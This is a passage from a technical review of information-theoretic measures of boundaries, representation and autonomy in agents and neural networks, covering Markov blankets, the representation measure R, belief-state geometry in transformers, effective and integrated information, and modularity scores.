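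The finding of dependence holds even though averages are crude summaries of a spot and its surroundings. If the full inside and outside were independent given the flux, their averages would be too, at least if the outlines used to compute them don't depend on the concentrations. A more serious limitation, which Pearson acknowledges, is that the test conditions on the boundary at one instant. Conditioning on the history of the flux might separate the inside from the outside better or worse. The test also covers only one chemical model with one group of settings.

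Pearson also calculated a version of Friston's free energy for the spots. It rose before a spot divided and fell afterwards, as one might hope in a system that regulates itself. But it closely tracked a much simpler quantity, the difference between a spot's profile and the average profile, and both depended partly on the spot's size. The spot's edge had already failed as a Markov blanket, so this pattern in free energy is not evidence that a system has one.

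### Boundaries that grow with the time horizon

How thick a boundary must be also depends on how far ahead one wants to predict. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) includes this dependence in its definition of a boundaried Markov process. In the paper, an agent is a pattern inside its environment, which is a collection of cells that follow a deterministic rule. Let M be the contents of some finite set of cells, and let B_k be the contents of another finite set. If M and B_k together determine the contents of M's cells exactly k steps later, then M, B_k and the rule for M form a k-horizon boundaried Markov process.

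Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. For a single cell and one step, the boundary is those eight neighbours. For two steps it is 24 cells, because the neighbours also change in response to their own neighbours. For k steps, a square of (2k + 1)² − 1 surrounding cells is sufficient, or 440 cells for ten steps. The cell and its one-step boundary determine the cell's next state but not the boundary's, so predicting further ahead requires including more cells.

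Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the boundary of an agent's internal state at some horizon coincides with its inputs, the agent and its environment fit a standard reinforcement learning model, in which an agent observes only part of the world's state and acts on it. This bases the usual division between agent and environment on how the parts of the world are connected. However, the definition of a boundary doesn't allow for partial leakage, because a set of cells either determines the future of the inside or doesn't, although the number of cells required can vary.

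### Why ordinary networks pass

For an ordinary network, zero leakage is equally automatic. A feed-forward network computes its activations from its input, so M = f(S) for some fixed function f. Once S is known there is no uncertainty left in M, and therefore

I(M;E|S) ≤ H(M|S) = 0.

A network with random weights passes this test as easily as one that has learned to recognise faces. Random noise in the units does not change the result, as long as the noise is independent of the world. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) similarly defines an agent so that its next internal state depends only on its present state and on what the environment presents at an interface. Independence from the rest of the environment over one step therefore follows from the definition.

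I(M;E|S) can be positive for a recurrent network even when nothing leaks across its boundary. This happens when the network's state holds information about the world that came from an earlier image and is missing from its current input. Infiltration is still zero, because the network's previous state and current input fully account for its next state.

Leakage can show that the list of inputs is incomplete. A researcher studying a language model might record only the user's message, unaware that the model also receives hidden instructions. Any information about those instructions in the activations would then show up as leakage. Adding the instructions to S would remove this leakage.

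The same reasoning applies to part of a network. A group of units is independent of everything earlier, given all the units that feed into it. These input units form the group's boundary, so it is more useful to ask how many units the boundary must contain. In a convolutional network where each unit receives signals from a patch three positions wide in the layer below, it depends on a patch five wide two layers down and seven wide three layers down, the same growth as in the Game of Life. In a fully connected network, even a single unit has the whole previous layer as its boundary.

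### An agent that keeps a note in a file

The boundary is harder to locate when a system stores information outside itself. For example, suppose an agent has one bit of memory, M, and can access an external file containing one bit, F. At each step, the agent reads the file into its memory, replacing what was there, then tosses an internal coin and writes the result to the file without keeping a copy. So M' = F, and F' is the result of the new coin toss.

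If the file is outside the system, M gives no information about M', because M holds an older toss. The file determines M', so nC is 1 bit. The calculation counts this bit as information from the environment, even though the agent produced it one step earlier. If the file is inside, the system is the pair (M, F), and nothing outside the pair affects either bit, so nC is 0.

Now suppose that, on a random 10 percent of steps, another program flips the bit after the agent writes it and before the agent reads it back. The bit the agent reads then depends on both the file and the other program. Knowing the file leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the bit the agent reads, which is the entropy of an event with a probability of 10 percent.

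| Place of the file | Interference | A* | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | None | 0 | 1 |
| Inside | None | 1 | 0 |
| Outside | 10 percent of steps | 0 | 1 |
| Inside | 10 percent of steps | 0.53 | 0.47 |

When the file is outside the boundary, nC is the same whether or not another program tampers with the file. The interference is visible only when the file is inside. Under the rule, an addition is justified if it raises autonomy and lowers non-closure, so the file belongs inside in both cases, even though the other program alters one bit in ten.

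The file could also be the boundary. Infiltration is then 0 without interference and 0.47 bits with it, because the other program affects what the agent reads in a way that cannot be seen in the file's recorded contents. The agent could detect the interference by keeping a copy of each bit it writes. It would then learn nothing new from reading an untouched file, so without interference nC would be 0 even with the file outside, and any non-closure would come from interference.

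*How to determine the boundaries of the mind* uses Markov blankets to argue that a mind's boundary sometimes extends to items in the environment. A notebook or a file is an obvious candidate. The arithmetic is compatible with that view but doesn't require it, since the account is consistent wherever the file is placed. When explaining a language model that starts each session afresh and relies on its own saved notes, there is a strong practical case for putting the file inside the boundary, because without the notes much of what the model does next would seem to have no cause.

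## What a network knows about the world beyond its current input

A recurrent network can retain something from an earlier image after the image has gone, and I(M;E|S) is then positive although nothing has leaked. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, use this same quantity to measure how much of the world a system represents:

R = I(E;M|S) = I(E;M) − I(E;M;S).

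The last term is the information common to all three variables. In Williams and Beer's decomposition, with M and S as the sources and E as the target, this term equals redundancy minus synergy, so it can be negative. R equals Unq_M + Syn, so it cannot be negative.

The measure conditions on the sensors because many things share information with the world without representing it in any interesting sense. Marstaller and colleagues give the example of a digital camera, whose chip maps the scene onto internal states almost one to one. If the scene is a lamp that is on half the time, I(E;M) is 1 bit, but the light falling on the chip already provides that bit, so R is 0. They reserve the word "representation" for internal states that stand in for something the sensors no longer show. Such states can be wrong, for instance if the lamp has since gone out.

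The example only works while the camera points at the lamp. If someone turns the camera to face a wall, the stored picture still shows whether the lamp is on (assuming nobody has touched the switch), and R rises to 1 bit. Marstaller and colleagues also say that a camera's pictures don't affect what it does next, but the formula doesn't take this into account. They therefore look for evidence that systems use the information they store by testing whether those with a higher R perform better.

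### Catching blocks with a blind spot

The test is a simulated game on a grid 20 units wide and 20 high, whose left and right edges join up. Blocks fall one at a time, moving one unit down and one unit sideways at each step. An agent on the bottom row can move left or right, and must catch blocks two units wide and avoid blocks four units wide. It has four upward-looking sensors, two on each side of a two-unit gap, so a small block can fit entirely within the gap, where no sensor detects it. Of the eight sensor patterns that can occur, only three identify the size of the block. The agent must also work out which way the block is drifting, which requires comparing readings from at least two moments.

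Each controller has 16 nodes: four sensors, two motor units and ten internal units. In one version, the nodes interact through logic gates with up to four inputs and four outputs. The other version is a neural network that sums weighted inputs and applies the tanh function. Marstaller and colleagues evolved both the wiring and the gates or weights instead of training them. In each generation, 100 controllers each faced all 80 combinations of starting position, size and direction, and the more successful ones left more copies, with random mutations. The researchers did 200 runs of 10,000 generations for each version.

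The calculation of R reduced the world to four bits: whether any sensor is active, whether the block is to the agent's left or right, whether it is small or large, and which way it is moving. M consisted of the internal and motor units, with the neural network's continuous values rounded to 0 or 1. The sensors determine the first bit, so it adds nothing to R at the same moment, and R can be at most 3 bits.

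| | Logic gates | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a perfect final score | 18 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Best final score, out of 80 | 80 | 77 |
| Correlation of final score with R | 0.55 | −0.10 (not significant) |

Average R rose over the generations in both types of network, and rose further in the logic-gate networks. Marstaller and colleagues speculate that the neural networks had more trouble forming memories because tanh units act roughly like AND gates, whereas the logic-gate networks could use any logical operation. They also conclude that R increases with fitness in both types. This is true of the averages over time, but any two quantities that rise during evolution will appear related in this way. Comparing finished runs is more informative, and among the neural networks, those with higher R showed no sign of scoring better.

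A later experiment counts against the idea that neural networks are unsuited to the task. In *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018) evolved each type of controller 400 times on a narrower, taller grid. Logic gates reached a perfect score in 154 runs, ordinary recurrent networks in 130 and LSTMs in 64. Both the grid and the design of the networks had changed, so it is unclear which change made the difference.

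A further difficulty is that the units respond to the sensors one step late, so M reflects the previous reading while R conditions on the present one. Even a controller that only reacts, with no other memory, can therefore have a positive R. Marstaller and colleagues found that M held more information about the world one step earlier than about the present world, and more still about the world two steps earlier. They attribute this to the time needed to work out the block's direction, but the one-step delay probably contributes too. Whether a sensor was active one or two steps ago is not a function of the present sensors, so a bit that could not count towards R when it is measured against the present world can count when it is measured against a past one.

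R also depends on how the agent behaves. It cannot exceed H(E|S), the uncertainty about the world that remains once the sensor readings are known. An agent that moves to get a better view reduces this uncertainty, and its R may then fall because it needs to remember less.

### Information that needs a key

Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, describe R as what a brain knows about its world "with its eyes closed", and as the correlation between internal states and the world after subtracting whatever comes from the sensors. Neither description fits the case where E and S are independent fair coins and M = E XOR S.

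With XOR, M provides 0 bits about E without the current input S, but M and S together determine E, so R is 1 bit and I(E;M;S) is −1 bit.

A real system could easily get into such a state. Suppose its only sensor showed E a moment ago and now shows S, an unrelated coin toss. If the system registers only whether the reading has changed, then M = E XOR S.

In *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019) compare XOR to a one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random key. Here E is the message, S is the key and M is the encrypted text. They find a weaker version of the same effect, which they call obfuscation, in gates such as AND. If M is 1 only when E and S are both 1, M alone provides 0.31 bits about E, but R is 0.5 bits.

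It is disputable whether R should count this synergy. In *Information Flows?*, James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) object to a similar use of conditional mutual information, to measure the flow from one time series to another. They argue that conditioning on a variable does not simply subtract its influence, and that in the XOR case the bit belongs to neither source alone. R assigns the bit to M, but I(E;S|M) is also 1 bit, so one could equally well say that the sensors represent E.

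James, Masante Ayala and colleagues (2018), in *Modes of Information Flow*, recommend a stricter measure from cryptography, the intrinsic mutual information. Applied to R, it is the smallest value of I(E;M|S) across all possible ways of blurring S. It never exceeds R, the value with no blurring, or I(E;M), the value with complete blurring.

| System | I(E;M) | R | Intrinsic information |
|---|---|---|---|
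| Camera facing the lamp: M = S = E | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory of a hidden bit: M = E, S unrelated | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M = E XOR S | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The intrinsic measure is closer to what Marstaller and colleagues set out to capture, since an XOR state cannot stand in for E when the sensors are off. But the system still has the information, because a unit that receives both M and S can recover E and act on it, even though a researcher who examines M alone will find no information about E. The result also depends on how one defines E. If E is redefined as whether the reading has changed, the same detector has an I(E;M) of 1 bit and all three measures agree.

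The choice matters in practice because Hintze and colleagues report that I(E;M;S) is mostly negative in this kind of task. When it is negative, synergy outweighs redundancy and R is larger than I(E;M). Reporting both figures would be sensible, since R alone doesn't measure how much of the information a reader of M could use without the sensors.

### When R has to be zero

If M is a function of S, as in a feed-forward network, R is zero for every choice of E, because knowing S leaves no uncertainty about M. Leakage is zero for the same reason, which was a good result for the boundary. By this measure, however, a feed-forward network represents nothing, no matter how well it performs.

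A transformer with fixed weights computes its activations from its context, the tokens (words or pieces of words) it has received and written so far, so R is zero if S is the whole context. Choosing each new token at random doesn't change this, because the chosen token joins the context. If S is only the latest token, R can be positive, because the activations also depend on earlier tokens.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a process that lets us calculate how much the choice matters. The process repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random digit, either 0 or 1. Let E be the current position in the pattern, and suppose a model has seen enough digits to identify it. Each position is equally likely, so E has an entropy of 1.585 bits. If the latest digit is 0, it is the fixed 0 with probability two thirds and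 the random digit with probability one third. This leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty, which M resolves. The result is the same if the latest digit is 1. With two digits, only the sequence 1, 0 is ambiguous, and it occurs a third of the time, while three digits are always enough to determine the position.

| Digits counted as S | R (bits) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.585 |
| The latest | 0.918 |
| The latest two | 0.333 |
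| The latest three or more | 0 |

The activations are the same in every row. R falls to zero because the person measuring it counts more of the past as input. For a recurrent network, it is natural to count only the current input, since earlier inputs are gone and only the internal state can preserve them. A transformer can still access its earlier tokens, so a positive R for the latest token does not distinguish remembering the past from looking it up again.

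Shai and colleagues mention research in which transformers trained on lists of Othello moves developed an internal representation of the board, which some people regard as a model of the world. The moves determine the board, so R is zero if S is the list of moves, and can be positive only if S contains less information than that list. An R of zero is therefore not evidence that a network lacks a world model.

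### Knowledge in the weights

A language model that can name the capital of France learned it from its training data and stores it in its weights. R doesn't measure this knowledge under either choice of S, because the weights and the capital of France are the same for every input, and a constant shares no information with any variable.

R could detect a fact stored in the weights only if both the fact and the weights varied. Suppose someone trains half of a large set of models on texts that name one city as the capital of an invented country, and the other half on texts that name a different city. E is the city named in a model's training texts, S is a question about the capital, and M is the activations as the model answers. R is still zero for any one model, but across the whole set it is 1 bit if every model has learned its fact, because the question is always the same while the activations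 depend on the weights.

The weights also contain general knowledge, such as the rule that the digits repeat the pattern 0, 1, random digit. Shai and colleagues distinguish learning such a rule during training from using it to work out the current position in the pattern. When R is positive for the latest token, it measures the result of working out the position. Learning the rule makes that result possible, but R doesn't measure that learning.

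### Beliefs about a hidden process

Since 2024, several groups have examined what transformers do with their context, using text from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a token with each move. Someone who knows its rules but sees only the tokens can keep track of a belief state, which is a list of the probabilities η_i that the process is now in each hidden state i. After token x appears, the updated probability of state j is

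η_j' = Σ_i η_i T_ij(x) / p(x),

where T_ij(x) is the chance of moving from state i to state j while emitting x. Dividing by p(x), the probability of x under the old beliefs, makes the new ones add up to one.

A belief state can contain more than a prediction of the next token. In the pattern of digits, an observer gives the next digit an even chance of being 0 or 1 after seeing nothing, after just seeing 0 then 1, and after just seeing 1 then 0. But an observer who has just seen 0 then 1 also knows that the next digit is random and the one after it is 0, while in the other two cases the observer is unsure.

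Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief about the current hidden state is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can arise form a fractal. They used linear regression to find a plane in the 64-dimensional space of final-layer activations where the same fractal appeared. It emerged gradually during training and collapsed to a point when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs. In a second process, every third digit was the XOR of the two random digits before it. Distances between beliefs explained 95 percent of the variation in distances between their representations, compared with 31 percent for differences in next-token predictions. The representation of these beliefs was spread across layers.

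R would not have measured any of this. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as a function of the token history that predicts the future as well as the full history does. R is therefore zero when S is that history. A belief state is also a Markov blanket in Pearl's sense, because the past and future are independent given that state. The activations cannot contain more information about the hidden state than the context does, and a network with random weights might preserve nearly all of that information. Training puts the information into a form that a linear calculation can extract, but mutual information does not measure this change.

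The match with ideal beliefs is only approximate. Ideal beliefs are updated one token at a time, while a transformer's attention draws on all earlier tokens at once. In one-layer transformers, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that attention starts from the belief one would hold without evidence and adds a separate correction for each token, usually smaller for more distant ones. This produces a fractal different from the ideal one, and later processing in the same layer brings it close to the ideal. More training does not necessarily remove the remaining error. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 small transformers for 10 million steps, and their beliefs became steadily more accurate. In one run of 100 million steps, the error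 began to rise again about halfway through and then levelled off. The network may have been settling on the nearest representation it could produce.

A network can also represent its beliefs about independent processes separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined the outputs of five independent hidden processes into single tokens, with no indication of which process contributed what. Representing every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only 10 and lose no information because the processes are independent. The trained networks used about 10 dimensions, in separate subspaces at right angles to one another, and larger networks with room for all 242 gave similar results.

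In *Beliefs in feedback* by Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), the text came from two simulated agents that responded to each other. The transformer again held a separate belief about each agent. When the researchers replaced its belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence, the prediction moved about 98 percent of the way to what the new belief implied. This is evidence that the network uses the belief, and neither R nor a regression can provide such evidence. However, the replacement did not work well for some of the processes they tried.

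All these networks had trained on the process in question. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six existing language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. At the best layer, a linear readout explained between 83 and 99 percent of the variation in the ideal beliefs. Inserting a different belief over the last ten letters shifted the models' predictions towards it, while inserting a random one did not produce the same shift. However, the next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so the part of the belief that determines them could account for the shift. To test this, Balcells and colleagues changed beliefs without changing the next-token probabilities. The change carried through to later layers, but it remains unclear whether it affects what the models predict further ahead.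 They also chose the processes partly because language models predict them well.

The findings of Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, are a reason for caution in interpreting such a readout. They compared 12 language models with several known prediction methods on 75 hidden Markov models, and no single method matched the models' behaviour throughout. In a small transformer trained on one process, attention went mainly to the most recent tokens, and a linear predictor based on the last eight reproduced the network's output weights almost exactly. In the language models, some of the information that could be read from early layers had no effect on later computation. A readout can also find a belief in a network that only stores recent tokens. For the pattern 0, 1, R, the last three digits contain everything needed to work out the ideal belief, so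 a sufficiently flexible readout would find that belief in a network that merely stored those digits, even if the network never calculated a probability.

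## Observed dependence and causal influence

Suppose someone records a system for a year and finds that its next state, M', is always the opposite of both its own present state, M, and the environment's present state, E. The system may be a clock with the rule M' = NOT M, or a follower with the rule M' = NOT E. Another year of recording won't show which, because the two rules give different results only when M and E differ, and they never do.

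An intervention can distinguish a clock from a follower. If a researcher waits until M and E are both 1 and then sets M to 0, a clock will show 1 at the next step, while a follower will show 0, as it would have without the intervention. One such test isn't enough, because two other deterministic rules, NAND and NOR, also fit the record. NAND gives 0 only when M and E are both 1, and NOR gives 1 only when both are 0. In this test, a NAND unit responds like a clock and a NOR unit like a follower. A second test, which sets M to 1 when both are 0, separates all four rules. The researcher can also watch the environment after changing M to find out whether the system drives it.

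### Setting the system's state

*Autonomy* defines causal versions of A* and A for this reason. For the causal A*, Albantakis sets M to each of its states as often as that state normally occurs, regardless of what the environment is doing, and calculates I(M';M) from the results. For the causal A, she also sets the sensors, through which the environment acts, and calculates I(M';M|E) with the sensors in place of E. The table gives both measures for the rules that fit the record, with M and E set independently to 0 or 1 with equal probability.

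| Rule | Observed A* | Observed A | Causal A* | Causal A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOT M | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| NOT E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NAND or NOR | 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

Effective information (EI) is a close relative of the causal A*. The difference is that one sets the system to all its possible states equally often, including states it never enters by itself. For a system with n states,

EI = (1/n) Σ_m Σ_m' p(m'|set m) log₂[p(m'|set m) / p(m')],

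where p(m'|set m) is the probability of next state m' after setting the system to m, and p(m') is the average of these probabilities over all m. EI is the mutual information between a randomly chosen starting state and what follows it.

Suppose a two-unit system stays at 00 forever, but would cycle through 01, 10 and 11 if someone put it in any of them. Its A* is 0, whether observed or causal, because it only ever occupies one state. Its EI is 2 bits, because each of the four states has a different successor. EI therefore describes the mechanism more completely, but much of that mechanism may be irrelevant to what the system does. This is a serious drawback for neural networks, where most combinations of activations probably never arise from any real input. Setting states with their natural frequencies partly avoids this problem, although it can still pair a system state with an environment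 in which that state would never occur.

The observed and causal versions of A can differ widely in a transformer, which stores activations from earlier words and reuses them as it generates text. Let M be these stored activations, M' the activations for the next word, and E the whole text so far. The text determines M, so the observed A is 0. But overwriting M while leaving the text unchanged will usually change M', so the causal A is positive.

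### Integrated information

Effective information doesn't show whether a system is one thing or several. It is 2 bits both for two units that swap values at every step and for two unconnected clocks. Integrated information, or phi, distinguishes these cases. It comes from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first published in 2004.

The calculation starts with the probabilities of moving between states, ideally found by setting the system to every state in turn. It then measures how much information the system's current state gives about its previous and next states, treating all states as equally likely beforehand. The next step is to divide the system into parts in every possible way, disabling the connections between them, and find the division that loses the least information. That loss is the system integrated information, φₛ.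 Separating the unconnected clocks loses nothing, so their φₛ is 0, while separating the swapping units removes all the information each gives about the other.

One repeats this for every set of units. A set that scores higher than every other set it overlaps with is a complex, which the theory treats as a single entity. A further quantity, Φ, is the sum of the integrated information of the groups of units within a complex and of the relations between their causes and effects. The definitions have changed between versions of the theory, and Albantakis uses an earlier version in which Φ measures how much the least damaging division changes this whole structure of causes and effects.

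Phi is zero by construction for a feed-forward network. A system counts as integrated only if each part both affects the rest and is affected by it. The later layers of a feed-forward network have no effect on the earlier ones, so disabling influence in that direction changes nothing.

A single pass through a transformer is feed-forward, so its phi is 0 whether its weights are random or trained. Phi therefore can't be used to compare transformers with one another. A score of 0 also doesn't mean that the parts are easy to study separately, since every unit in a layer may depend on every unit in the layer before. When the model generates several words, the last layer can influence the first, but only through the word the model has just written. If the text counts as part of the system, phi is no longer guaranteed to be 0, but the computation needed to calculate it grows exponentially with the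 number of units.

Even a system with loops can have a phi of 0 while behaving exactly like one with a high phi. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes a 117-unit computer that simulates a four-unit system. The computer needs eight updates for each step of the original but goes through the same sequence of simulated states. The four units form a single complex, while the computer as a whole has a φₛ of 0 and breaks up into 24 small complexes, partly because its signals pass through bottlenecks. The phi of a network diagram can therefore differ from the phi of the chip that runs it, and the theory applies to the chip.

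### The dispute over phi

Marshall, Tononi and colleagues identify Φ with the quantity of consciousness. The best-known objection is that very simple systems can have enormous values of Φ. In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that the Φ of a grid of inactive logic gates would grow without limit as the grid got larger.

Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, proves a similar result for a ring of units, each of which takes the XOR of itself and its two clockwise neighbours. The proof covers rings of eight or more units whose number is not a multiple of three. When all the units are 1, Φ exceeds 26 million for a ring of 20 units and 10⁴⁶ for a ring of 40. The other two measures are far smaller. Observed A* is 0 because 1 XOR 1 XOR 1 is 1, so a ring in this state never changes. Effective information is 20 bits for 20 units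 because no two states of the ring lead to the same next state.

Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, respond to Aaronson's example of an inactive grid with a high Φ by arguing that a high Φ need not mean more consciousness. On their reading, an inactive grid of any size would experience only an unchanging, empty space. This makes the example a weaker objection to the theory, but they concede that it leaves unclear what aspect of experience Φ captures.

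Barrett and colleagues also object, more basically, that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems. The theory requires searching every way of grouping a system's matter into components and its history into time steps. For some groupings, the next state depends on the past as well as the present, and the formula then has no unique answer. They conclude that all published figures for brains are proxies for Φ, not approximations to it, because an approximation needs a defined target and a bound on the error. Different proxies often move in opposite directions when the same parameter changes. Marshall and colleagues call some of these proxies practical approximations, but agree that they aren't a reliable test of the theory.

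This objection only partly applies to an artificial network, because its designers know its units and update rules, and researchers can choose to treat those units as the components. Phi then measures how tightly interconnected a small network is, and researchers can use it this way without accepting any claim about consciousness.

### Agents that follow a path

Albantakis compared observed and causal measures on networks small enough for every measure to be calculated. Each network controlled a simulated agent that had to follow a path, with symbols marking the left and right turns. The networks had four or five sensors, three motor units and up to four hidden units, all binary. Albantakis evolved both the connections and the logic functions, so that equally skilled agents could have very different wiring.

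The task had three versions. In the first, 0 always meant left and 1 always meant right. In the second, the meanings of the two symbols were assigned at random for each trial, so an agent had to discover and remember them. The third was like the second but used four possible symbols. Albantakis ran 50 independent simulations of each version, over 50,000 generations for the first and 150,000 for the others, and took one agent from the end of each run. All 50 agents completed every path in the first version, compared with 31 in the second and 16 in the third. The analysis covers only these 97 agents, which also completed two paths that had not been used in their evolution.

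| Measure | Differences between tasks | Differences between agents on the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Observed A | About 0 bits without a need for memory, about 1 bit with it | Very small |
| Causal A | Higher in both memory tasks | Considerable |
| Phi | Highest on average in the two-symbol memory task | Always 0 without a loop between hidden units |
| Share of actions caused by hidden units | Small | Large |

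To calculate the observed A, Albantakis treated the last four sensor readings as the environment. Because the agents are deterministic, the observed A equals the uncertainty about an agent's internal state that remains once those readings are known. In the two-symbol task, the remaining bit is probably the meaning of the symbols, which the agent learned earlier in the trial, so counting more of the sensor history as environment might reduce this uncertainty to zero. The bit is harder to identify in the four-symbol task, where two of the successful agents had no working sensor for the turn symbols and must have solved the task another way.

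The causal A had a correlation of 0.70 with the observed A, but it varied much more among agents doing the same task and was generally higher. It was higher partly because Albantakis set the sensors and internal units to every combination equally often, which produces more varied behaviour than the task does. The rest of the difference comes from influences between successive internal states that didn't show up as correlations during the task. Effective information was close to the causal A, with a correlation of 0.93.

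Intervention changed measures of complexity even more. Albantakis estimated how far one could compress a record of each network's activity, first during the task and then after setting the network to every possible state with its sensors held fixed. The ranking of the three tasks by complexity reversed between the two measurements. In the task that required no memory, the environment accounted for almost all the complexity, while the networks evolved for the memory tasks were capable of more complex activity than they displayed.

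The last row of the table covers the immediate causes of an agent's actions. For each action, Albantakis identified which sensors and hidden units had caused the state of the motor units, and divided the credit using Shapley values, which average a contributor's effect over all possible orders of adding the contributors. The hidden units' share did not correlate with any other proposed measure of autonomy. One agent had a high share despite a low causal A and a phi of 0, while another had a low share but an intermediate causal A. An internal state can evidently have a large influence on later internal states but little on the next action, or the reverse.

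Phi depended strongly on wiring. Every agent had at least one unit that fed back into itself, but some had no loops between different hidden units, and their phi was always 0. Both kinds of agent succeeded in all three tasks. An earlier experiment had suggested a closer connection between phi and memory. Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, evolved similar agents to catch or avoid falling blocks, and found that phi rose over the generations and rose further in environments that demanded more memory. Memory may well encourage integrated wiring when units are scarce, but the path-following agents show that memory doesn't require it, because a unit that feeds back into itself can store a bit on its own.

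Some of these measures therefore describe the task and others describe the wiring. The observed A distinguished the tasks that required memory from the one that didn't, but a person could have guessed that from the rules of the game. It would not help much in choosing which of two equally successful networks would be easier to decompose. The causal measures do distinguish such networks, and Albantakis sees little reason to prefer observational measures when the causal structure is known. This is good advice for a network with four hidden units, but a larger network has far too many states to set one by one, so a researcher has to choose which interventions to make, and the result depends on that choice.

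### Attempts on language models

*Can "Consciousness" Be Observed from Large Language Model (LLM) Internal States?* (Li, 2025) applied phi to the activations of four language models. The models read people's answers to questions about what characters in short stories believe or intend, and Li tested whether better answers produced a higher phi. To make the calculation possible, Li compressed the thousands of activations for each word into four numbers, rounded each to 0 or 1, and counted how often each of the 16 possible states followed each of the others in the text.

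Better answers tended to have a higher phi in a few combinations of model and task, but the difference was statistically significant in only one. A simple summary of the same compressed activations, taken from the beginning and end of each passage, predicted the scores better in all but one comparison. Li concluded that the activations showed no significant sign of consciousness.

The result shows little about how self-contained the models are. Li counted transitions in recorded text without setting any states, so the calculation has the same weakness as the year-long record of the clock. The four numbers for one word may not affect the four for the next, because both sets may depend only on the text. A different text would give different transition probabilities with the same weights. The same objection would have applied to a positive result.

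*Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* (2026) moves further from the original measure. It describes training a language model to increase its "intrinsic information", which is calculated for each word the model produces. The paper uses this substitute because phi takes too much computation, and acknowledges that it covers only a system's power to affect itself, not whether the system is more than a set of independent parts. The second property distinguishes phi from effective information. A model could therefore score higher on the substitute without becoming more integrated.

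The most informative attempt combines recordings with interventions. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the transformer components that bring in information from earlier words. (In one model they instead studied experts, blocks that the model switches on selectively.) They recorded the overall size of each head's output while the model wrote 100 tokens, treating each token as a time step. For every pair of heads, they then estimated how much synergy and how much redundancy persisted from one step to the next. Synergy was relatively high in the middle layers, and redundancy in the early and late ones. This pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually.

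They then tested whether the synergistic heads mattered. Ablating heads in order of synergy changed the models' predictions more than ablating them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads lowered scores on a set of mathematics problems more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to the redundant heads lowered them least. In one small model, reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, worked better when it updated only the more synergistic half of the heads. Training on worked examples showed no such difference.

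These interventions are good evidence that the selected heads are important. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) goes further and describes the synergistic core as causally necessary for abilities that require integrating information. The ablations don't establish that the heads matter because they are synergistic. These heads are concentrated in the middle layers, where damage might be especially harmful for some other reason. Comparing the effects of ablating them with those of ablating less synergistic heads from the same layers would help separate the two explanations.

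The synergy scores are observational. Two heads can have related activity because they respond to the same text. The scores also use the size of each head's output but not its direction, which carries much of its content, a limitation that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. They rely on Williams and Beer's definition of redundancy, which is disputed. The scores seem useful for choosing which heads to intervene on, but they don't measure how much one head influences another.

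## Modules found by clustering a network's units

Even one layer of a network has too many possible groups of units to score them all, so researchers use clustering as a shortcut. They give each pair of units a number for how closely the two are connected, and a program looks for groups whose units are strongly connected to each other and weakly connected to the rest. Network scientists call such a group a module, whether or not it has a function of its own.

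### From a network to a graph

In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) turns a neural network into a weighted graph, which is a set of points, called nodes, joined by edges that each have a strength. Every unit is a node, including the input pixels and the outputs. The strength of an edge is the absolute value of the weight between two units, so it doesn't matter whether one unit excites or inhibits the other. The graph omits biases, the constants that units add to their weighted sums. In a convolutional network, a node is a whole channel, meaning all the units that apply the same filter at different places in the image.

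Two scores are common for judging a division of a graph into modules. One is the modularity Q of the network scientists Newman and Girvan:

Q = Σ_c (w_c − v_c²),

where w_c is the share of all edge weight that lies inside module c, and v_c is the share of edge ends attached to its units. If the ends were joined at random, one would expect a share v_c² of the weight to fall inside c, so Q measures the excess over chance. The other score is the normalised cut,

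Ncut = Σ_c cut(c) / vol(c),

where cut(c) is the weight of the edges that leave module c, and vol(c) is the total edge weight of each of its units, added up. A good division has a high Q and a low normalised cut. (Some authors halve the normalised cut.)

If two triangles are joined by one edge and all seven edges have strength 1, each triangle contains 3/7 of the edge weight and 7 of the 14 edge ends, so Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) = 0.357. One edge leaves each triangle, and each triangle has a volume of 7, so the normalised cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.286.

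| Division of the six units | Q | Normalised cut |
|---|---|---|
| The two triangles | 0.357 | 0.286 |
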